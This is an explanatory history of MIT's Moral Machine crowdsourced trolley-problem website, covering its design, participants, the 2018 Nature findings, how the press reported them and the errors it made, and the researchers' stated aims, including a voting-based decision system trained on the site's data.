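# The Moral Machine in the media and public debate, 2016 to 2019

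## What the Moral Machine was and how it reached millions of people

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. In each case, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the visitor compares pictures of the two outcomes and clicks on the one that seems more acceptable. A team at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened the site in June 2016. By the end of 2017, visitors from 233 countries and territories had made nearly 40 million choices. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*, published in Nature in October 2018.

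The Moral Machine's crashes are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers use versions of this case to work out when it is right to kill a few people to save more. The Moral Machine kept the choice between two outcomes but put a computer in charge of the vehicle and gave the victims ages, jobs and body types.

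The site grew out of "The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles", a study of self-driving cars by the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, published in Science in June 2016. They had surveyed nearly 2,000 people. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, respondents thought a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put the occupants first. Awad and Dsouza write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the three researchers came up with the website six months before the paper appeared, while discussing a follow-up in a bakery near MIT.

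Edmond Awad, who already had a doctorate in computing, was then a master's student in Rahwan's group. ALL DIGITAL's short biography, *Edmond Awad* (2023), credits him with leading the site's design, development and research. According to the contribution statement in the Nature paper, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon planned the research and designed the experiment with Awad and Sohan Dsouza, and Awad and Dsouza built the platform and collected the data.

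### One session

A session has 13 scenarios. In each, the visitor decides which of two groups of one to five characters dies and which lives. The outcome is certain, and nobody is merely injured. The twenty possible characters are a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, an athlete, a doctor and an executive of each sex, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

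The scenarios vary by nine factors, six of which concern the characters: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Each session has twelve scenarios, two for each of these six factors, plus a thirteenth that is entirely random. The other three factors vary at random across the twelve: whether the car has to swerve or stay on course to spare a group, whether that group is in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians are crossing on green, on red or with no signal. These three combine in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways. In the Nature paper's supplement, Awad and colleagues multiply that by 1,421,927 possible line-ups of characters to get about 26 million scenarios.

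The program chooses the characters on each side according to the factor being tested. In a scenario about sex, it matches each woman with her male counterpart, such as a female athlete with a male athlete or a female doctor with a male doctor. In a scenario about numbers, both sides start with the same characters, and the program then adds more to one side. This design let the researchers calculate, for each factor, how much more often respondents spared characters with one trait than characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scenario. The researchers call this measure the average marginal component effect; a plainer name is the preference effect.

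Dsouza explained the choice of these nine factors in *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* (2017), an interview with the mapping company HERE. He said that the numbers of people came from the trolley problem, the choice between passengers and pedestrians came from the nature of cars, and the rest had made a difference in earlier psychological studies. At a seminar in November 2017, a journalist asked Awad what would stop someone from adding race. According to Knight Science Journalism, a fellowship programme at MIT, Awad said that two psychologists and two anthropologists on the team had settled the list. This cannot be quite right about the anthropologists, because the two Harvard specialists in cross-cultural behaviour joined when the data were already coming in, and the Nature paper does not name them among the designers.

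After the thirteenth choice, the visitor sees a summary. It shows the character they spared most and the one they sacrificed most, then nine sliders that compare their priorities with the average for all previous visitors.

### Built to be shared

Varying nine factors at once takes far more answers than an ordinary survey can collect, so the makers needed many participants. In *Moral Machine*, the master's thesis on the project, Awad (2017) treats going viral as a condition of success. The experience had to be short, easy to start and attractive, and it had to give users a "personality mirror". Awad and Dsouza write that they modelled the site on personality quizzes. The summary page was therefore both a reward for visitors and an advertisement for the site, with buttons for posting it to social networks. Visitors could also create and share their own dilemmas.

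Awad acknowledged in *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, an interview six years after the launch, that some of these decisions "were not ideal for a scientific experiment". The team would have liked to know as much as possible about the participants, but had to keep the questions few and the text minimal.

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to press a button to read a description of each scenario. Those who didn't had to work out from a small icon that a figure was, say, a female doctor. In their Nature paper, Awad and colleagues compared people who had opened the description with people who had not. The two groups' preferences ran in the same direction but were stronger among those who had opened it, so the published effects may be somewhat too small. The questions about age, sex, income, politics and religion were optional and always came after the 13 scenarios, to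 avoid boring people. Awad and colleagues concede that the game could have influenced the answers on politics and religion.

### The waves of traffic

The site opened on 23 June 2016, the day the Science paper came out, and crashed thirty minutes later. Awad and Dsouza had thought of it as "a mere companion survey". Press coverage of the paper brought more visitors than the server could handle while they were on a flight to a conference in Chicago. They began repairs in the taxi from the airport and spent the next two days on them. Awad later recalled that the site crashed constantly for the first few weeks.

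That first wave of coverage was mainly about the Science paper, but it also mentioned the website. Rahwan's *Moral Machine*, a page of publications and press, lists more than thirty items on the paper, from the New York Times to El País. By August people were writing about the site itself. MetaFilter's *The Moral Machine* (2016), a forum post of 8 August, invited readers to choose between their passengers and an old lady with a dog, and an early commenter wondered whether human drivers have time for anything beyond instinct. On 11 August Jacob Brogan cited the site in Slate as evidence of how hard it is to get people to agree on such decisions. Currier (2016) reposted an extract the next day under Slate's headline, *Should a Self-Driving Car Kill Two Jaywalkers or One Law-Abiding Citizen?*

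The best-known headline of this period, Popular Science's *MIT Game Asks Who Driverless Cars Should Kill*, is blunter still. The article is undated but probably appeared in the summer or early autumn of 2016. It discusses the first death in a Tesla on autopilot as recent news, and Rahwan lists Popular Science with the coverage of the 2016 paper. It also describes the game's final page as having a link for opting out of the research, but doesn't mention the demographic survey that the team added in October.

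In the article, Kelsey Atherton describes playing the game, sending a car carrying a pregnant woman into a barricade to save five others and sparing some cats and dogs because they were crossing legally. Atherton also noticed a real problem with the format. Because several factors change at once, players may not know whether they sacrificed pedestrians for jaywalking or for being old. The article's only outside expert, the law professor Ryan Calo, thought the exercise was "more pedagogical than pragmatic".

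Other outlets then retold the Popular Science article. The car-sales site Cars.com ran a version titled *'Moral Machine' Ponders Driverless Dilemma of Who Dies*. Automation World's *Morality Game* can be traced to the article by a mistake in the name of Rahwan's group, Scalable Cooperation. Popular Science misprinted it as "Scalable Corporation", and *Morality Game* calls it "Scalable Corp." and describes it as a company in partnership with MIT.

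The biggest wave of visitors came in early October, when users of the discussion site Reddit voted the Moral Machine onto the front page twice. Many of them tried to turn their choices into rules, such as minimising harm or making passengers bear the risk. *Solve trolley problem scenarios with MIT's Moral Machine* settled on making passengers bear the risk, and described the whole exercise as "really uncomfortable". On 12 October Awad told a conference that the site had had about two million users and 14 million responses, according to live notes in Joho the Blog's *Perception of Moral Judgment Made by Machines* (2016). The number of responses was already more than a third of the number of decisions in the Nature paper.

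After Reddit, the site spread on YouTube, where popular gamers filmed themselves playing and agonising over their choices. Awad and Dsouza single out jacksepticeye. Scientific American mentions PewDiePie but reports that people mostly heard about the site by word of mouth. The site also did well on Japanese Twitter and on VK, a Russian social network, and the team made sharing buttons for both in the local language. Awad and Dsouza recall having the nine translations done "by year-end", but according to the Nature paper, the team added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish one after another between November 2016 and March 2017.

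Rahwan told American public radio that "at some point we were getting 300 decisions per second", as quoted in KQED's *Should Self-Driving Cars Have Ethics?*. He did not say when this happened, but the 39.61 million decisions collected over eighteen months average a little under one per second, so the traffic must have been extremely uneven.

Nearly all of this history comes from the people who built the site. Forum posts and articles show that it was circulating in the summer of 2016, but they provide no independent evidence of how many people visited or what led them there. Awad and Dsouza write that they "aren't certain" how far the Moral Machine amplified, or was amplified by, each of several developments in the same period: the first major crash of a self-driving car, a US government policy on such vehicles, a string of start-ups and a revival of trolley-problem jokes online.

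### How many people

The totals in circulation differ because they come from different dates and count different things.

| Date | People | Decisions | Surveys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2016 | about 2 million users | 14 million | – | Joho the Blog |
| May 2017 | about 3 million users | over 30 million | 300,000 | Awad |
| 14 November 2017 | 4 million visitors | 37 million | over 500,000 | Knight Science Journalism |
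| 20 December 2017 | 2.3 million respondents | 39.61 million | 492,921 | Awad and colleagues |
| Six years after launch | about 8 million | 100 million | – | *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust* |
| August 2023 | over 10 million users | 100 million | – | ALL DIGITAL |

The number of people seems to fall by almost half in five weeks between the third and fourth rows, but the rows count different things. The third counts four million visitors, many of whom presumably looked and left, and the fourth counts the 2.3 million people whose decisions the paper analysed. Awad also said at the November seminar that three million of the visitors had completed the task, which is more people than the paper has respondents, even including those who gave up partway. The three million were most likely sessions, since the paper counts 2.86 million completed sessions and one person could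 play several times. At 13 decisions each, those sessions account for about 37.2 million decisions, and unfinished ones would supply the remaining 2.4 million.

The main text of the Nature paper puts the number of people who completed the demographic survey at 492,921, while the reporting form at the end lists demographic information for 586,000. The larger figure probably includes people who answered only some of the questions, though the paper does not explain the difference. MIT News printed 491,921, which looks like a one-digit typo.

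### Who played

The respondents were mostly young men. The Nature paper's reporting form lists 27% of those who gave their details as women and 2% as "other", which leaves about 71% men. Most respondents had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and Awad says most had low incomes. Compared with census data on the US population, the American respondents were younger and more often male.

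The press got this roughly right. Scientific American's ratio of three men to one woman is a little high, since the paper's percentages give about 2.6 to one. Its "peak age of 18" is compatible with a majority in their twenties and thirties, although the paper's text gives no peak age. Visitors could see how they compared with others without filling in the optional questionnaire, but the magazine said they had to complete it first. The researchers reweighted the answers only for the United States, but KQED carried the statement that they had done so "to match a country's demographics", which readers could easily take to mean every country.

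These percentages describe only the respondents who answered the survey, between a fifth and a quarter of the total. They had selected themselves twice, first by visiting the site and then by agreeing to answer more questions. The survey went up about four months after the launch, so it probably missed most of the visitors who came from Reddit in early October, the largest wave. Nobody knows how old those visitors were or how many were men.

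## How the press reported the 2018 results

Nature published the results online on Wednesday 24 October 2018. By the end of that week the BBC, the news agency AFP, the American broadcasters NPR and PBS and many other outlets had covered them. Most reported the main findings correctly, but many headlines were about whom a car should save or kill, while the findings describe what visitors to a website preferred.

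### What the visitors preferred

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues call these possible building blocks for discussions of machine ethics, whether or not policymakers endorse them. The fourth strongest preference was for sparing pedestrians who cross legally over jaywalkers, and the fifth was for sparing people of higher status, which in the published analysis means executives over homeless people. The preferences for the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers were weaker. The weakest of the nine was for keeping the car on course.

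The researchers also ranked the individual characters. The baby in the stroller came first, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. At the bottom of the ranking, respondents spared criminals less often than dogs but more often than cats.

A respondent's age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference to these preferences and never reversed one. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine scores were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest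 in the Southern. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets than the others did, and strong preferences for women and for the fit.

Several of the national differences correlated with cultural and economic measures. Respondents from individualistic cultures put more weight on saving the larger group, those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries favoured executives more. These are all differences of degree. The clusters show how far a country is from the average, so a low score on age does not mean that its people would rather save the old. Shariff told Scientific American that there was no place where people on average preferred the old to the young.

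### What a preference effect of 0.49 means

The preference effect for age is 0.49. This does not mean that 49% of people wanted to spare the young, but that respondents spared the younger group 49 percentage points more often than the older one. They had to pick one of the two, so the shares add up to 1. If *p* is the share of choices that spared the young, then

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, so *p* = 1.49 / 2 = 0.745.

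Respondents spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. In the paper's supplement, Awad and colleagues also interpret the effect for age as the gap between these two rates when the car has to choose between a young group and an elderly one. By the same arithmetic, the effect of 0.06 for staying on course corresponds to a split of 53 to 47.

The figure for age, 0.49, combines three comparisons: children against adults, adults against elderly people, and children against elderly people. "Younger" would therefore be a more accurate label than "young", as noted in the supplement. Bonnefon's description of the finding as a priority on "saving children", in AFP's *Do or die?* (2018), fits the ranking of characters better than it fits this number. The 74.5% figure is also not the share of people who spared the young, because one person who always spared them and another who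 did so half the time would together produce almost the same figure.

The effect also depends on which groups the program paired. By the time the paper came out, the team had started adding a few scenarios with the same type of character on both sides, but it left these out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expected that giving them equal weight would halve the effects for age, sex, fitness, status and species, since a trait that both groups share can't affect the choice. They expected the effects for law, passengers and swerving to grow, and the effect for numbers to stay the same. If so, the effect for age would be about 0.25 and might no longer rank in the top three. None of the press coverage discussed here addressed this.

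### The press releases

Some of the coverage's language about what cars "should" do came from the researchers' side. MIT News titled the university's press release *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?*, and the subheading described a survey that "reveals ethics preferences and regional differences". The text is mostly about preferences. It quotes Awad saying "we don't know yet" how cars should make such decisions, and adds that knowing people's preferences "could, in theory, inform" the software.

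The Nature paper cautions that the public's preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that policymakers should not take the data as the final word on what society prefers, because the respondents had selected themselves. The release leaves out both cautions, so reporters who included either must have got it from the paper or its authors.

Nature Asia's Japanese version of the Nature release is headlined *【人工知能】自動運転車が従うべき道徳的規則とは*, which means roughly "What moral rules should self-driving cars follow?" The text says that putting such cars on the road will require ethical rules that people generally find acceptable, and that the findings may inform the debate about them. The release from CNRS, the French research organisation that employs Bonnefon, has a purely descriptive headline, *Autonomous vehicles and moral decisions: what do online communities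 think?*, but its text says that the preferences "may guide decision makers and companies in the future".

Journalists could also use expert comments supplied by Scimex (2018), an online service for the press. One came from Hussein Dia, a professor of urban mobility in Australia who had no part in the study. He praised its insights into the preferences and expectations "that should guide autonomous vehicle behaviour", a stronger claim than any in the MIT release.

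The paper's title was also grander at first. The manuscript that Awad and colleagues deposited after peer review is called "The Moral Machine Experiment: 40 Million Decisions and the Path to Universal Machine Ethics", and the published version keeps only the first four words. One sentence in the manuscript also has respondents favouring overweight people over athletes, an error that was corrected before publication.

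### The headlines

Visitors to the website answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?", so an editor who used "should" in a headline may have been repeating that question and wasn't necessarily making a mistake. But the paper can only report the visitors' answers, and a reader who sees the question above a news story about a scientific study may expect the study to have settled it.

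The table compares six articles, and its two middle columns show whether each article's text includes the paper's cautions. The BBC published *Driverless cars: Who should die in a crash?*, and PBS published Leventhal's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* (2018). MIT Technology Review, which MIT owns, published *Should a self-driving car kill the baby or the grandma?* (2018). The NPR article is the one KQED carried.

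| Outlet | Headline wording | Warns about the sample | Says policymakers need not follow the public | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | "should die" | vaguely | no | none |
| MIT Technology Review | "should … kill" | yes | yes | none |
| AFP | "Do or die?", no "should" | yes | yes | none |
| PBS, by Leventhal | "should … save" | yes | no | Patrick Lin, Preeti Adhikary, Sameer Maskey |
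| NPR, on KQED | "should … have ethics" | yes | no | Daniel Sperling |
| Scientific American | "should … save" | no | no | Patrick Lin, Noah Goodall, Aimee van Wynsberghe |

Five of the six headlines use "should", and none uses "would" or "prefer". Only AFP and MIT Technology Review reported the authors' view that experts may overrule the public, and neither quoted anyone from outside the team. The three outlets that sought outside opinions did not report that view. NPR itself asked whether carmakers or regulators should take people's preferences into account at all, and answered by citing the German ethics commission's ban on distinguishing between people by age or sex.

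These six headlines are a chosen sample, so they can't show how typical such headlines were or what readers concluded from them. Answering those questions would require a systematic count of the coverage and a study of readers.

Other outlets used descriptive headlines. The subheading of The Verge's *Global preferences for who to save in self-driving car crashes revealed* (2018) congratulated "young people, large groups of people, and people who aren't animals". Fortune's headline, which began *Swerve to Save the Homeless Person or the Executive?* (Laursen, 2018), introduced the article as an account of how people around the world "differ". The subheading of Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) described the survey as showing whom participants "prefer" to be spared, although the article's first paragraph adds that the findings may help guide how driverless cars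 act.

RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, was at the other extreme. It introduced a panel discussion with "Old people and animals should be sacrificed if an autonomous car crashes". RNZ presented this moral conclusion as the study's finding, but the study had found that most choices went against the old and the animals. RNZ also said that the cars will "be programmed to choose one group over another". Fronteras Desk's *Researchers Crowdsource Ethics Problems To Guide Self-Driving Cars’ Decisions* is milder, but its headline also presents the answers as a guide for cars' decisions, a use that the authors had described more cautiously.

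### When the headline and the text disagree

MIT Technology Review followed its question about the baby and the grandma with "Depends on where you're from". The full article gives a careful account of the researchers' views. It reports that they did not mean the results to dictate what countries should do, and that Awad found the preference for high-status people concerning.

The headline is misleading even as a description of the results. Where people came from affected how strongly they favoured the young, but they did not favour the old in any country. Awad and colleagues plot this preference for 87 countries on a scale marked from 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds roughly to sparing the young 70% to 80% of the time. The headline's mention of a baby is also a problem, because the scenarios about age used boys and girls, adults and elderly people, but no babies. A baby could face a grandmother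 one against one only in the random thirteenth scenario.

Karen Hao's MIT Technology Review article seems to have had a second headline. *The Moral Compass*, from the newsletter NextDraft, linked to it as a study that "aims to help AI solve the self-driving trolley problem", which is close to the use that the article's text disclaims. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a critical essay published by the US National Academies, lists 2018 press pieces by Hao and by Aarian Marshall, who covered the study for Wired, as examples of "Trolley Optimism", the idea that one can settle what is right in a trolley case and then program cars accordingly. The label fits the headlines of Hao's article better than its text.

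The World Economic Forum reprinted the text of MIT's press release, by Peter Dizikes of the university's news office, under a new headline, *A self-driving car can choose who dies in a fatal crash* (2018). MIT had asked in its headline how people should program such cars. According to the new headline, a car can already make the choice, but in the release Awad speaks of decisions that driverless cars "might have to resort to".

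The text of some articles made stronger claims than the paper did. According to MIT News's summary of the Fortune article, Laursen wrote that global carmakers "will need to use the findings", at least in how they sell their cars. Fast Company said the researchers believed that carmakers and politicians "will need to take all of these variations into account". But Awad and colleagues wrote that manufacturers and policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of local preferences. Popular Mechanics said the researchers concluded that people "want to see algorithms that reflect their personal beliefs", but the paper doesn't report that finding. Its respondents chose between crashes, and someone may think that a car should save the child without wanting their own opinions written into its software.

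The same list has notes on the Washington Post, Wired and the New Yorker. The Post described a study of how a car "should respond" to extreme trade-offs. Wired reported that the researchers wanted to start a conversation and "to guide those who will eventually make the big decisions". The New Yorker, which covered the subject in January 2019, treated the site as a way to crowdsource public opinion. These are a university's summaries of its own publicity, so they are a poor guide to any criticism the articles contained.

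### Errors of fact

Several mistakes can be checked against the Nature paper and its supplement.

| Where | What it reported | What the paper has |
|---|---|---|
| BBC and MIT Technology Review | The experiment dates from 2014 | The site opened in June 2016 |
| BBC | One possible victim was "a herd of cows" | The only animals were a dog and a cat |
| BBC | Germany had introduced a law on the subject | An ethics commission had issued guidelines |
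| AFP | The site went online in ten languages | It opened in English, and nine more came later |
| AFP | Nature published the study on Thursday | It appeared on Wednesday |
| PBS, by Leventhal | Every scenario set passengers against pedestrians | Some set pedestrians against other pedestrians |
| Scientific American | There was no bias toward inaction | There was a small one, of 0.06 |
| Nature Asia | About 40 million people took part | 2.3 million people made about 40 million decisions |

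Most of these errors are harmless. The wrong launch date is odd because two outlets made the same mistake, and both wrote that the results had come "four years after" the launch. They didn't get the date from the MIT release, which doesn't include one.

The mentions of cows may stem partly from the researchers' loose wording. Awad and colleagues write "humans over animals" at one point in the paper, and the MIT release refers to "other animals", though the experiment tested only pets. On PBS, Preeti Adhikary, an executive at an artificial intelligence company, responded to the finding by noting that cows are sacred in parts of Asia. Her point is reasonable for animals in general, but the Moral Machine collected no data on it.

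The press also misinterpreted some of the statistics. Leventhal wrote that people who tolerated jaywalking tended to come from countries with weaker governance, greater cultural distance from the United States and less individualism. Only the first is a finding about jaywalking. The paper relates cultural distance to all nine preferences taken together, and individualism to the preferences for larger groups and for the young. Scientific American wrote that "gender-equal countries" favoured women most. The measure used covers only life expectancy and the sex ratio at birth, so a country could score well on it and still have few women in parliament or in paid work. The magazine also wrote that the researchers took the national patterns as evidence that their young, male respondents were generally representative of their countries. The paper calls the patterns a good sign about the reliability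 of the data, but warns that the samples may not be representative.

The BBC reported that the researchers acknowledged their work "was not a controlled study". This describes the weakness slightly inaccurately. The program assigned the scenarios at random, as in any proper experiment, but the team could not control who took part.

Confusing people with decisions matters more because it makes the sample seem about seventeen times larger than it was. Nature Asia's release gives 40 million participants in the first paragraph and 40 million decisions in the third. The day after publication, the philosophers Lazar and Klein (2018) also wrote in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars* that "almost 40 million people" had used the website. They may have got the number from Nature's press office.

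## What Awad and his coauthors said the results were for

Respondents to the Moral Machine spared executives more often than homeless people. That is a descriptive claim, about what people prefer or believe. It does not imply the prescriptive claim that a self-driving car should do the same. That conclusion requires another premise, such as that cars should do whatever most people prefer. Awad and his coauthors said many times that they did not hold this premise. They did think that policymakers should take account of public preferences in more limited ways, and some of what they wrote and built goes further than their disclaimers.

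### What they told journalists

At the MIT seminar in November 2017, almost a year before the Nature paper, the journalist Jane Qiu asked Awad how the team would stop legislators from misreading the results and turning them directly into policy. According to Knight Science Journalism, Awad said that the study was the beginning of a discussion and not the end, and that policymakers might use it to "determine what they should study more".

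Besides giving general cautions about public opinion and the self-selected sample, Awad and colleagues write in the Nature paper that their findings do not mean policymakers should "necessarily" let cars favour children, women, athletes or executives. They are much firmer in a footnote in the supplement, where they "do not endorse the valuation of any humans above others" and do not suggest that cars should discriminate by "any of the classifications presented in Moral Machine". Taken literally, this rules out age, which the main text treats as a possible building block for machine ethics. Few readers are likely to have come across the footnote, which explains the term "social value" on the fourth page of a long technical document.

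On the day of publication, Awad and Dsouza wrote that as media coverage grew, they had done their best to explain that they were not prescribing the use of the data to train real cars or trying to replace moral philosophy. They wanted to start a conversation that would include the public, industry, legislators and philosophers. Evidently, well before the headlines of October 2018, people had been taking the project for a way to program cars.

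Awad was consistent across several interviews that week. He told AFP that experts "don't have to cater to the public's interests" but should know how the public might react when something goes wrong. Johnson's (2018) Washington Post article, *Self-driving cars will have to decide who should live and who should die*, quotes him making the same point about a crash in which a child gets no special treatment. Rahwan told Johnson that a public poll shouldn't be the foundation of AI ethics, and that "we should take public opinion with a grain of salt". In *Should a self-driving car kill the baby or the grandma?*, Awad said the right response to the preference for high-status people was "Hey, we could quantify that", not "Oh, maybe we should use that".

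Awad made his clearest statement to the philosopher Patrick Lin, who was writing for Forbes. In *Does AI Ethics Need to be More Inclusive?*, Lin (2018) quotes him as saying that the team was trying to show "descriptive ethics" and that normative ethics, "which is how things should be done", should be left to experts. In November Awad returned to the Knight fellowship (KSJ) and said of the users' decisions, "We don't believe [they] should be implemented."

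By February his wording was looser. In *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, Awad (2019) wrote that the visitors' answers "could help inform the regulation and programming" of self-driving cars, and asked whether the team could use them "to build a new kind of moral compass". Using the answers to inform decisions was consistent with everything he had said before. But people use a compass to choose a direction, so readers of the essay's opening could reasonably have expected the answers to determine how the cars behave.

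Shariff was blunter when Sehgal interviewed him for *BPR Interviews* more than a year after publication. Asked about Germany's rules for driverless cars, he said, "I don't think ethics is a democracy", and added that the majority could be wrong because it lacked the training of the ethicists on the German committee.

Six years after the launch, Awad blamed the press for much of the confusion. In *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, he complained of "clickbaity headlines" about MIT crowdsourcing moral decisions for self-driving cars. He said the headlines made it seem that the team planned to collect data and program the cars itself, and that angry readers then wrote articles criticising the website for a goal it did not have.

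### Experts decide, but they should know what the public thinks

Awad and his coauthors said that experts should make the rules and should know public opinion so that they can foresee a backlash, explain rules that people will dislike, and sometimes break a tie.

Awad told the 2017 seminar that, according to experts, self-driving cars would prevent 90% of accidents. They can do so only if people buy them and tolerate them on the road, and people may refuse if they find the cars' ethical rules repugnant. Even a rule that every ethicist endorsed could then lead to more deaths by keeping people in more dangerous cars. Rahwan made this argument in a TED talk, citing the earlier survey in which people said they would not buy cars that the state required to minimise total harm.

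This is a legitimate way to get from opinion to policy advice, because its premise is that saving lives is good, not that popular rules are right. It treats public opinion as a possible obstacle to saving lives. But the evidence is weak, because the Moral Machine had no questions about which cars people would refuse to buy or how they would react to a real crash.

Awad and his coauthors' main example is the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of experts in ethics, technology and law. They describe its 2017 report as the only attempt up to then at official guidelines for ethical choices in automated driving, and they compare two of its rules with the Moral Machine's results.

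| German rule | What most choices on the site favoured | What Awad and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Human life takes priority over animal life (rule 7) | Humans over pets | The rule agrees with public expectations |
| No distinctions by personal features such as age or gender (rule 9) | The younger over the older and, less strongly, women over men | Policymakers may keep the ban, but will have to explain it and face a backlash |
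| No clear position on sacrificing a few people to save more (rule 9) | More lives over fewer | The public would strongly support such programming |

Awad and colleagues predict a "strong backlash that will inevitably occur" when a self-driving car sacrifices children, but the data can't support "inevitably". Shariff, who thought the ban on using demographic characteristics was "great" in the abstract, told Sehgal that norms about new situations can change quickly. People who mostly encounter driverless taxis as pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers might come to accept cars that treat all lives equally, even when they are the passengers. Experts could therefore adopt the public's preferences or try to change them. *The Moral Psychology of AI*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, argues for studying moral preferences whether people "should be educated or accommodated".

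Using public opinion to break ties is different because it would change the rule itself. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a later essay from Awad's team in Behavioral Scientist, finds a contradiction in the German report. According to the essay, the commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. (The Nature paper says only that the commission left open the option of programming cars to reduce injuries.) The essay suggests that where experts cannot agree, they could let citizens' preferences decide.

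The experts would still choose the options, so the public could not bring back a rule the experts had rejected outright. But a finding about what people prefer would decide which of the remaining options should be adopted, so it would matter a great deal whose opinions were counted. The essay partly addresses this by calling on governments to run their own surveys with representative samples.

Awad also gave an example of a preference that experts had "better ignore": the priority that people in some countries give to those of the highest status. Shariff hoped that no country would program cars to consider pedestrians' socioeconomic status, but he expected local differences in how cars deal with jaywalkers. He wanted governments, not manufacturers, to make these decisions.

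### Passages that go beyond description

Some passages in the Nature paper fit this position less well. In the introduction, Awad and colleagues write that decisions about the cars' ethical principles "cannot be left solely to either the engineers or the ethicists". A week after the paper came out, Awad told Lin to leave normative ethics to experts. The two statements can be compatible if the experts are policymakers who listen to the public, but the emphasis is quite different.

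The paper first presents its three strongest preferences as possible "essential building blocks for machine ethics, or at least essential topics" for policymakers. This wording leaves open whether the preferences should be built into machine ethics or only discussed. The discussion section calls them building blocks for "discussions", which is easier to defend. Nicholas Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts at Lowell, told Johnson that the cutoff after the third preference was arbitrary. Adding the next two would have included the preferences for law-abiding pedestrians and for people of higher status, and Awad and his coauthors plainly didn't want status as a building block.

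Awad and colleagues also use a finding about opinion to question how widely a German guideline applies, one that forbids those who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who are not involved. They write that the variation between countries in tolerance of jaywalkers "limits the generalizability" of the guideline. This could mean that the guideline would be less popular in some places, which is a descriptive claim, or that it would be less valid there, which is a prescriptive claim that the data can't establish.

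The final paragraph is the most prescriptive. It describes machine ethics as an opportunity to decide "as a community" what is right or wrong, and to ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Strictly, "these" refers to whatever the community decides, which may not be what visitors clicked on. But the next sentence is about the preferences "expressed through the Moral Machine", and many readers probably took the two to be the same. The website also encouraged this reading. According to KQED, visitors were asked in a video on the site to "help us learn how to make machines moral".

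### The system that learned from the votes

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad et al., September 2017) is the strongest evidence against reading the project as purely descriptive. The paper presents "a general approach to automating ethical decisions" and tests it on choices that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine. Its seven authors include Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, as well as Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

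The system first learns a model of each voter's preferences. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, a later analysis, describes these models as linear functions whose parameters the system averages across the population. Suppose that a list of numbers *x* describes one outcome of a crash, such as how many children and how many passengers survive. Voter *i* has a list of weights *β<sub>i</sub>*, one for each number, and the voter's score for the outcome is the weighted sum *β<sub>i</sub>* · *x*. With *N* voters, the average weights are

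*β̄* = (*β*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*.

The system scores each outcome of a new dilemma with *β̄* and picks the one with the higher score, so it can decide cases that no visitor saw.

The later analysis covers how this averaging affects voters in the minority. If 60% of voters give youth a weight of +1 and 40% give it −1, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The system therefore overrules the 40% and spares the younger group in every dilemma where the groups differ only in age.

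The press understood what the system was for. The Outline's *What would the average human do?* described an AI that would choose the same victim as the average Moral Machine voter. Futurism's *Crowdsourced Morality Could Determine the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and Alphr's *An AI has been taught to make moral decisions like humans* followed, and both quoted The Outline. In *Recent press*, a post on his website, Procaccia (2017) called the Outline article "a nice story" and linked to coverage by Axios and Bloomberg.

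The Outline asked Procaccia whom the system would kill in various cases. If it had to choose between a homeless person and someone who was not, it would kill the homeless person. The Outline also noted that the new German guidelines would rule out such a system because it considered characteristics like age and gender.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, objected that crowdsourcing "doesn't make the AI ethical", but makes it ethical or unethical in the way that large numbers of people are. Procaccia said the system was not ready for deployment and called it "a proof of concept, showing that democracy can help". He accepted that the approach had limitations, but thought its promise depended on whether one believed in democracy, and that "overall democracy works".

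Calling the system a proof of concept answers anyone who feared that MIT was about to install it in cars, but not Grimmelmann, whose objection would apply just as much to a finished product. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues later gave a further reason for doubt in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which reports that when users could state their preferences directly, they favoured treating people of high and low status equally. A system trained on users' choices between crashes would act on the bias in those choices, and the paper concludes that users "would likely be unhappy" if anyone did so.

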